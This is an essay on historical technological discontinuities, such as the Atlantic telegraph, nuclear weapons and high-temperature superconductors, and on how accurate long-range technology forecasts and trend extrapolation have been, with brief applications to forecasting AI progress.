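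Nothing suggests that the first nuclear weapons also made explosions suddenly cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400, and the same explosive energy from one additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that developed the bomb, over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is crude because the nuclear figures cover a whole bomb, while the TNT figure covers only the explosive. There are also too few early prices to establish a trend.

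The size of the jump made by the first transatlantic telegraph cable depends heavily on the measure. Until 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, and the average speed of the fastest crossings was rising by about 0.2 knots a year. The cable carried a 140-character message at an effective 455 knots, compared with 14 knots for the best ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates that this jump equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, and that a better cable opened in 1866 brought another jump of 1,335 years.

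The first cable was barely usable. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send. An engineer then raised the voltage to strengthen the signal, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages. Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a broader measure, the amount of information a line can carry multiplied by the distance, and found no jump of ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015.

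The number of jumps in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, as noted earlier, depends on which curve the analyst extends. Exponential or linear trends give eleven in cargo capacity, up to 77 years for HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled ship of 1860. The hyperbola that removes them, from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), can be written as

tonnage = (a ÷ (1869 − year))^(1/3)

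where a is a constant. A curve of this form through the largest ship of 1637, which measured 1,522 tons, gives about 3,000 tons for 1839, when the record was 3,104. It also gives a ship of infinite size in 1869.

The curve works much less well as a forecast. Someone in 1804 who drew the same type of hyperbola through the record ships of 1637 and 1804 would have expected infinitely large ships by 1850. The actual record in 1850 was still 3,104 tons. The date of 1869 comes from data that nobody had in 1804, so the fit shows that the history was smooth in retrospect but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

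The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, had about six times the capacity of any earlier ship. It was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend for the navy's ships, but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend, the most possible because that trend reaches infinity in 1869. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere puts the jump in length at only about 40 years.

### Jumps in technologies that nobody picked for jumping

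Sempere later tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever progressed abruptly. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample) and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps. That is about 8% of the technologies, which he rounded up to 10%.

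For the technologies with big jumps, excluding printing, the average wait for a jump was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. Sempere estimated from this a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will jump at some point, and so about 0.1% a year for one picked at random. AI Impacts' average is also 0.1% a year, but the agreement means little because Sempere counted technologies and AI Impacts counted measures. For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it does have one, 2% a year. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment.

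An AI Impacts researcher replied that the sample mixed narrow items such as condoms with broad ones such as robotics. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is likely to include a jump even if jumps are rare in each one. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of the broad items and 24% of the narrow ones, but this is weak evidence because there were so few cases. A more basic weakness is that one person made all the judgements, knew how famous each invention was, and seldom had numbers to check the judgements against.

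Other commenters disputed his suggestion that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. It was about ten times the size of the largest model four months earlier. But OpenAI had built it to test whether a known scaling law would continue to hold. The law did hold, so any jump was in how much a company was willing to spend.

### Who expected the ten largest jumps

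AI Impacts compared each jump with the earlier trend in the same measure. People at the time could also use physics, laboratory results and newspapers to predict a jump. The first two columns of figures below come from AI Impacts' data, and the last column lists what an outsider could have noticed beforehand.

| Event | Years of progress at once | Multiple of the previous record | Advance sign |
|---|---|---|---|
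| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 8,500 | 4.8 | Unknown |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 | 6 | Under construction from 1854 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | 32 | A company raised money for it in 1856 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | 78 | The cable of 1858 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | 2.5 | None, as Germany built it in secret |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | 4 | A newspaper offered a prize in 1913 |
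| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 132 | 1.9 | Under construction from 1927 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | 2,400 | Published physics up to 1940 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | 35 | Rockets' growing range |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | 140 | 2.7 | A related discovery in 1986 |

The multiples give a better idea of what comparable jumps would look like in AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a jump by the same multiple as the George Washington Bridge's would equal about six months of progress. A jump like the first telegraph's would equal about three years, and even one as large as that of nuclear weapons would equal only about six and a half years.

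In half of the ten cases, a project or a prize gave the public at least two years' notice. That notice is useful, but it starts only when the project does, so nobody could have learned of the *Great Eastern* from its shipyard in 1850. Announced projects can also fail. Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the Atlantic cable, led five attempts to lay one between 1857 and 1866. The third worked for a few weeks and the fifth worked for good, so anyone who expected every attempt to succeed would have been wrong three times.

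The idea of an Atlantic cable was older than Field's company. In 1843, fifteen years before the first Atlantic cable, the inventor Samuel Morse, who had tested an underwater cable in New York harbour, wrote to the US Treasury that a telegraph across the Atlantic was certain to come, but he gave no date. The size of the jump was easy to foresee, because telegraphs on land already carried messages far faster than any ship. It was harder to foresee how fast the cable itself would be. The physicist William Thomson had worked out that signals would slow with the square of a cable's length, but the company's own electrician rejected his theory. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have changed the date of working communication by years, and nobody could have predicted that effect from a trend.

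Nuclear weapons are the hardest of these cases to judge, because how foreseeable they were changed so much between 1933 and 1941. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the methods then in use, in which physicists fired charged particles at atoms and nearly all the particles missed. But the year before, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which atomic nuclei do not repel because it has no electric charge. Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech and realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could sustain itself. In 1934 he applied for a patent that covered chain reactions, but he did not know which element would work, and the ones he favoured turned out to be unsuitable.

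Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the known masses of atoms to calculate that each split released tens of millions of times as much energy as a typical chemical reaction between atoms. From then on, a physicist could work out the rough size of the possible jump in explosive power, whereas the trend in explosives implied another doubling in about the year 2540.

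Physicists still disagreed about whether a bomb could be built. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium unlikely. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by Szilard, which said that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. Seven months later, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in a memorandum for the British government that about a kilogram of nearly pure uranium-235, the rarer form that splits easily, would be enough for a bomb. They estimated that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. Their minimum was far too low, and the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of uranium. But they were right that an aircraft could carry a bomb, five years before one did.

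Dates were harder to forecast. In July 1941 a British committee that had followed up the memorandum expected enough material for a first bomb by the end of 1943. The first test came in July 1945, so a forecast made two and a half years ahead was off by about a year and a half.

Before 1938, then, nobody could have forecast the bomb's date or method, because a necessary fact was missing. By 1940 a few physicists could forecast it, but many other people forecast it poorly. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bomb's first use, even physicists did not generally think it possible. The warning was short partly because governments acted on it quickly. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it learned that one was feasible. Secrecy then hid the progress from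 outsiders.

High-temperature superconductors come closest to a jump that nobody expected. In 1957 three physicists published a theory of superconductivity that later won them a Nobel Prize, and most of the field took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. The record had stood at 23 kelvin since 1973, so the trend gave no reason to expect a jump either. In 1986 two researchers at IBM's laboratory in Zurich found superconductivity at around 35 kelvin in a ceramic, a type of material few people would have tried. They had been searching such materials for about three years, so they must have thought it might work, but outsiders had no public evidence from which to forecast it.

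The record of 93 kelvin, which AI Impacts counts as the large jump, followed about a year later and was less of a surprise. Late in 1986 Paul Chu's group in Houston had found that squeezing the new ceramic sharply raised its superconducting temperature. This suggested that replacing some of its atoms with smaller ones would have a similar effect without the pressure, so the group and its collaborators in Alabama tried yttrium and reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* finds that progress also sped up, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. A forecaster who knew only the long trend would have missed both the jump and the new rate, though someone following the laboratories closely could have expected something like the jump a few weeks ahead.

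Histories of successful inventions make foresight look easier than it was, because we remember the people who turned out to be right. In 1964 the physicist William Little proposed that certain long organic molecules might superconduct at room temperature, but researchers searched for two decades without finding one. A fair estimate of how often such predictions succeed has to include Little's as well as those of Morse and Szilard.

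### Signs that a breakthrough is near

A forecaster without inside knowledge might still learn from how breakthroughs usually unfold. Rick Korzekwa worked on the AI Impacts cases, and Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, lists four regularities he noticed:

- The first version of a new technology is nearly always of little practical use.
- Progress then speeds up.
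- Lesser-known but substantial advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
- Experts still disagree about what will work right up to the breakthrough.

The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. But within eighteen months surgeons had used lasers on eyes. For the next fifteen years, the peak intensity of artificial light doubled about every six months, compared with about every ten years before 1945. Bright electric lamps and explosive flashes had begun to improve quickly before the laser appeared. Manhattan Project scientists disagreed about the first bomb, and some expected it not to go off at all.

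If the pattern of poor first versions holds for AI, people would often see a dangerous ability in a weak form before they had to deal with a strong one. The interval could be short, though, and nuclear weapons had none. The Manhattan Project had scarce materials, a lot of money and an urgent need for a usable weapon, so its engineers solved the practical problems before the first test. Korzekwa thinks a government effort costing billions of dollars could likewise produce an AI system that is dangerous in its first version.

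Korzekwa puts the chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%. He drew them from cases that people had suggested as possible discontinuities, and he had not tested the patterns statistically. He also looked at technologies that succeeded, which is a problem for forecasting because experts disagree about technologies that never work too. Disagreement suggests that a breakthrough is near only if it is more common before successes than before failures. What counts as the "first version" is also partly a matter of choice. Inventors built steam devices in antiquity, and Thomas Newcomen built a commercially useful engine in 1712, so the choice changes the starting date by well over a thousand years.

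### Some measure always looks smooth

A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* rejected the whole exercise, arguing that a historian who digs through enough archives can nearly always find some number that rose steadily before an event. The event then counts as continuous even if it overwhelmed everyone it affected. The European conquest of the Aztecs, for example, could count as continuous because European shipbuilding had progressed steadily beforehand.

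The telegraph and the atomic bomb support this objection. Each was a huge jump on one measure but showed no clear jump on another. Someone who tracked the cost of explosive energy through 1945 would have had no reason to revise their forecast. Yet burning out a large part of Tokyo that March took nearly 300 bombers, and in August one bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima. People can also abuse the choice of measure to find jumps. Narrow measures, such as the speed of an Atlantic crossing, jump easily because a new technology doesn't count until it can cover the whole distance.

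The objection is convincing if someone picks the measure afterwards, but much weaker if forecasters name their measures beforehand and explain what would follow from a change in each. AI Impacts suggests that the measures people care about most may move more steadily, because so many people are looking for small improvements to them. If so, these measures are the easiest to forecast. They may still leave out what matters, as measures of cost did in 1945.

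A smooth trend in one measure can be used to forecast a jump in another. Until 1957 the fastest way to deliver a bomb across the Atlantic was by aircraft, at a few hundred knots. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so the distance it has to cover determines how fast it must travel. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots. Rockets' range was growing steadily from a low level. Once they could cross the ocean, the record for delivery speed would jump by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate, unless aircraft had caught up. Anyone who charted rockets separately from aircraft could have predicted that jump and its approximate size several years ahead, though the date would have depended on how fast rockets improved. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee that a rocket with a range of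 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union flew one twelve years later, but Bush never said how many years he meant, so we can't tell whether he was wrong.

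## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

To measure how often forecasters are right, researchers can check a whole set of old forecasts, dull ones included, against what happened. This is fairer than relying on stories about Szilard or Bush, because people retell only the striking ones. Few researchers have done such a check on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Their results range from 14% to 89% correct, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as correct.

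### Computers and hibernation

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). Albright counted forecasts with an average rating of 2 or better as accurate, and about 45% met that standard.

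About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication and widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication equipment had been visibly growing more capable and cheaper for years. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped the trend continue. Forecasters of hibernation had no such trend to extend. Albright offered this explanation after the results were known, and one of the nine fields had to score highest. But two later studies of other forecasts, described below, also found that people forecast information technology better than most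 other kinds of technology.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, and on that reading he judges them hugely overconfident. If they gave every item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. With the same 90% confidence, the computing and communication forecasts alone would score about 0.17. These figures may be unfair to Kahn and Wiener, who denied that the book was an attempt to predict the future.

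### Whether and when

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 forecasts about the equipment armies would have by about 2020. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed yet. A technology counted if anyone in the world had built and fully tested a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit.

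The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts earned at least half credit. That share rises to 89% if forecasts count as correct whenever researchers were still developing the technology with some success. Forecasts about sensors, networks and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

Some of the forecasts were easy, such as that computers would be common on the battlefield and that armies would use drones as scouts, which the United States had already done in the Gulf War of 1991. Without a baseline, nobody can say how much of the 0.76 came from forecasts like these. Kott and Perconti conclude that the long-term future of technology is "not unknowable". Their evidence supports this for technologies that people already had in mind, but it doesn't show that the forecasters knew much that other informed people did not.

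Fye and colleagues (2013) used a harder test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. The study grew out of an analysis of 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after the predicted date. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

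The same forecast can be right under one scoring rule and wrong under the other. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a new sensor for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. The forecast is right under Kott and Perconti's rule, which requires only that the sensor exist by 2020. It is wrong under the 30% rule, which requires the sensor to appear between about 2013 and 2027.

Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen at some point, but that forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate on timing. A plausible reason is that experts know what is feasible, whereas a trend line gives a date for reaching a given level. The physicists of 1940 and 1941 fit this pattern, since they were right that a bomb was possible but wrong about when it would be ready. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers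 and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain why from their data.

### A target that widens with lead time

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from spacecraft to population. Researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of them. Mullins dropped 12 that had missed by more than 23 years and analysed the other 423. About 36% of those were hits under the same 30% rule.

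Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best among the methods with a reasonable number of cases. Before the 12 exclusions, 48% of them were hits, compared with 16% of forecasts based on expert opinion. But all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the think tank RAND, and nearly half of the successful trend forecasts came from one United Nations report on urban and rural population, which usually changes slowly. The comparison is therefore partly between subjects, not just between methods. Trend forecasts also did well on technology, with 19 hits out of 28 in a NASA report on space.

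People who rely on trends can still forecast badly. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is known for extending exponential trends, as 7% accurate. Luu criticized Kurzweil for, among other things, habitually rounding facts in an optimistic direction. Even an accurate trend in computing power isn't enough to predict which products people will build with it, or when.

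Mullins also reported that no lead time was more accurate than another. This seems to contradict the steep drop that Fye and colleagues found, but much of the result is explained by Mullins's scoring rule, which allowed larger errors for longer lead times. A ten-year forecast made in 1970 had to be right to within three years, so the event had to happen between 1977 and 1983. A thirty-year forecast made in the same year could be off by nine years, so the event could happen any time from 1991 to 2009. If errors triple when the lead time triples, the hit rate under this rule stays the same.

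Mullins calculated the chance that a guess would succeed if the event were equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. The last column below gives this chance for each range of lead times.

| Lead time | Hits | Width of the target | Chance that a guess hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 (34%) | 7 years | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 124 (34%) | 8 to 13 years | 13 to 22% |
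| Over 20 years | 94 of 252 (37%) | 14 to 23 years | 23 to 38% |

At ten years, the forecasters beat the guess by 22 percentage points. Beyond twenty years, they beat it by at most 14 points, and at the longest lead times they may not have beaten it at all. So their skill could have fallen a lot with lead time even though their hit rate stayed flat.

The study's claim that every method beat guessing is weaker than it sounds. The statistical test assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing unless the data clearly showed otherwise. After the exclusions, expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time and guessing 21%, but the experts still passed because the sample was too small to prove that they were worse.

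### Why these studies teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019) looked for good records of long-range forecasts and paid for one, but concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he could learn little from any of them. His first complaint is that many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is clear enough. But a 1964 RAND report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 counts as one. The same report predicted reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, because governments may stop collecting the figures.

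Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Many of the old reports don't mention confidence at all, and those that do typically use words like "likely", which different readers take to mean very different odds.

The most serious problem in judging whether the future can be forecast is the lack of a usable baseline, because a forecaster can score highly by predicting only what everyone already expects. Muehlhauser suggests comparing old forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a simple extrapolation of past data, but in most cases neither exists. He also found the guessing models used by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins unconvincing. A guess spread evenly over 59 years leaves out things any newspaper reader knew at the time, such as which technologies companies were already building.

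He adds that the forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. These faults also weaken the case for pessimism, because a vague, careless forecast's poor score is weak evidence of how well a careful one could have done.

### Forecasts with probabilities, 25 years on

One set of forecasts avoids most of these faults. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts could be scored by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts with a baseline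 that gave every country the same probability, equal to the rate at which change actually occurred. This baseline was demanding because nobody could have known that rate beforehand. The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
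| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists' score for forecasts 25 years ahead was half the baseline's. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. One of them wrote in 1997 that North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb, and it tested one in 2006. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the baseline shrank from about a third at five and ten years to about an eighth at 25, and specialists did no better than non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues think one plausible reason for the difference between the two topics is that bomb engineering follows better-understood principles than the politics of secession.

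These results count against the idea that all foresight disappears within a few years, but they don't show that people can foresee technological jumps. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and only three countries on the nuclear list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, tested weapons after the forecasts. Anyone who followed the news could have ruled out Sweden. The researchers concede that they asked easy questions in a quiet period of history, but they report that the nuclear specialists kept their lead when the comparison covered only the hard cases.

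### Jumps that nobody forecast

All the studies of technology forecasts above measure how many predictions came true, but not how many of the important developments anyone had predicted. Suppose forecasters in 1970 named ten future technologies, and eight of them arrived by 2000. They would score 80%, even if forty important technologies arrived in that time and the 32 they missed included the biggest jump of the century.

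Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap, and warn that failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon is as serious as expecting one that never comes. Their list did include a few forecasts that an unexpected advance could have proved wrong, such as one that laser weapons would not be available. Mullins's data included no forecasts that something would not happen before a given date, so an invention nobody foresaw could hardly lower anyone's score.

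Studies that start from published predictions leave out developments that nobody predicted, and this omission matters a great deal for jumps. In the technologies that AI Impacts studied, someone who always extended the trend could have had an excellent hit rate while missing about a seventh of all progress. Outsiders had no public evidence pointing to the ceramic superconductors of 1986, so such a study would probably have left them out.

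*Welcome to the Future* describes a list in which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke contrasted expected inventions with unexpected ones. The expected ones include telephones and submarines, which arrived, and telepathy and immortality, which did not. A study of past predictions could score these, but it would miss the unexpected ones, such as X-rays. Clarke chose his examples informally, so his list can't show what proportion of discoveries were surprises.

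Tetlock's method makes it possible to count some of the events that forecasters missed, because every forecaster had to give a probability for every country on a fixed list. It can't count misses for countries that nobody thought to list. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the nuclear specialists gave less than even odds in about a quarter of the cases where a country went nuclear. For border changes that happened, both specialists and other forecasters gave less than even odds more than half the time.

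Researchers doing a proper study of omissions would have to start by listing the important advances in a field over some period, using a rule for importance that they had fixed before looking at any forecasts. They would then search a defined archive, such as every forecast in certain journals during the previous twenty years. The archive needs limits because a determined searcher can find someone who predicted almost anything. The researchers would also have to count the failed predictions in the same archive, because otherwise a field in which people predicted everything would seem to have forecast well.

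They would also need a rule for matching forecasts to events. William Little's 1964 proposal of room-temperature superconductors was right that the record temperature for superconductivity could rise far above its level at the time, but wrong about the material. It might count as a forecast of the 1987 jump under a loose rule and as a failure under a strict one. Judges who know what happened will tend to be generous in matching forecasts to events. One check would be to mix plausible inventions that never arrived in with the real ones and see how often the judges find "forecasts" of those too.

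Even then, omissions are hard to interpret, because someone who never mentioned ceramic superconductors might have thought them impossible or might never have considered them. Future studies could partly fix this by asking for a range of values on a measure instead of a list of inventions. If a physicist in 1980 had given a 90% range for the highest superconducting temperature reached by early 1987, the record of 93 kelvin would have tested that range even if the physicist had never thought about ceramics. This method works only for quantities that people already measure, so it would have missed X-rays.

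## How fast trend extrapolation loses accuracy

A forecast range is useful only if it has the right width, and it should be wider for twenty years ahead than for five. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for how quickly the range should widen when a forecaster extends a trend. They tested it with hindcasts on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer.

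### A trend with lasting shocks

Many products get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of their cost falls in a roughly straight line. The familiar way to forecast is to fit a line through all the data and read off a later point. This treats every departure from the line as temporary, as if costs would return to the old path after an unusually cheap year. Farmer and Lafond assume that departures last. If a better factory makes a product 10% cheaper than expected this year, their model expects it to stay 10% below the old path. Each year,

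y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n is a random shock drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility.

The true drift is unknown, so the forecaster estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. This average equals the difference between the latest value and the value m years earlier, divided by m, so the values in between don't affect it. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift.

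Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and past shocks have distorted the estimate of the drift:

error = sum of the τ future shocks + τ × (true drift − estimated drift)

When quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Each future shock has variance K², so τ of them contribute τK². An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the two contributions add up:

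standard deviation of the error = K√(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.15 for solar panels. For a forecast based on ten past changes, the standard deviation of the forecast error five years ahead is 0.15 × √7.5, or about 0.41. This error is in the logarithm of cost, and e^0.41 is about 1.5, so the actual cost will be within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast roughly two times in three. Twenty years ahead, the standard deviation is 0.15 × √60, or about 1.16, which is a factor of 3.2. A 95% range would then extend almost a factor of ten either way.

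At short lead times, most of the error comes from new shocks. Once the lead time equals the number of past changes, uncertainty about the drift contributes as much error as the shocks do, and beyond that the total error grows almost in proportion to the lead time. The trend never becomes completely uninformative.

Although extending the trend becomes less accurate at longer lead times, its advantage over a forecast of "no change" can grow, as long as the drift stays constant. The no-change forecast misses the whole drift, so its expected squared error is τK² + τ²μ². Extending the trend beats this baseline at every lead time whenever the true drift is larger than K/√m, about 5% a year in the solar example. If costs really fall by 10% a year, extending the trend cuts the expected squared error by 53% at five years and by 70% at twenty.

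Shocks in consecutive years often go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's surprise carry over into the next year's change. Errors then accumulate faster than they would with independent shocks, which partly cancel. For long lead times and long histories, the carryover multiplies the squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, the value that best fitted their hindcasts, the multiplier is 1.9. In the solar example, the full formula then gives a factor of 1.7 at five years and 4.7 at twenty.

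The forecaster also has to estimate K, and a few years of data give a poor estimate. Allowing for this multiplies the squared error by a further (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. This multiplier is about 1.3 for ten past changes and 2 for five.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

For each technology and every possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond used only the six years of costs up to that point to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so they could pool errors from steady products such as milk and erratic ones such as memory chips.

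The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts. The version with independent shocks underestimated the squared errors by about half, while setting θ = 0.63 gave a good match at nearly every lead time. However, that value was chosen to match the errors. Averaging the estimates from the separate technologies gives only about 0.25, which the paper's tests rejected. The good fit to the overall size of the errors therefore partly reflects how θ was chosen. The fit to their growth with lead time is better evidence, because a single value of θ had to work for twenty different lead times.

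The forecasts also overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than 6,391 independent forecasts would. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounted for about a fifth of the forecasts. Giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall result.

Farmer and Lafond included trends that broke during the years covered, so the errors they measured already reflect ordinary trend breaks. Forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the sixteen yearly changes they tested, which suggests that most drifts were fairly stable. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

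These hindcasts mainly test calibration, meaning whether the forecast ranges had the right width. With only six years of solar prices, the formula's range for prices twenty years ahead extends a factor of about seven above and below the central forecast, even if the forecaster knows the true volatility.

### Production curves and expert estimates

An experience curve, also called Wright's law after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, relates cost to production instead of time. Under this law, each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage, which is about 23% for solar panels. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six laws would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law was the most accurate.

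Experience curves have only a small advantage over a plain time trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on 51 technologies and found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, even though the experience curves were given the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

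Extrapolating cost from time and from total production usually gives similar forecasts, because production usually grows exponentially too. Solar panels' total production grew by 0.318 log units a year, and their cost fell by 0.380 log units for each log unit of production. Together, these rates imply that cost fell by 0.121 log units a year, which matches the trend fitted directly against time. Total production is also smoother than yearly output, so it seldom adds information that the date doesn't already provide. The two methods would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up or stalled. AI forecasters can similarly plot capability against time or against training compute, and the two should give similar answers as long as compute grows at a steady rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists limits on compute among the things that could slow the trend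 in time horizons.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from various past years, made by experts and by four statistical methods, with actual costs in 2019. The experts had answered structured surveys, while the statistical methods projected costs from their past relationship with either time or production. The forecasts covered six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of cell that make hydrogen from water (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

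The statistical methods predicted costs better than the experts did. The methods' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The studies of old forecast documents also found that extrapolating trends predicted timing better than expert opinion did. But the longest lead time in the cost comparison was ten years, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warned against generalising from so few technologies.

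Both the experts and the statistical methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and markets. The formula can't account for a shared cause like this because it gives a range for one technology at a time and doesn't estimate how often many trends will break at the same time.

Expert forecasts of costs can be too low or too high. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for decades. Wind experts' forecasts were too high. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that the costs experts expected for 2050 were 50% lower in a 2020 survey than in a 2015 one, because prices had fallen so fast.

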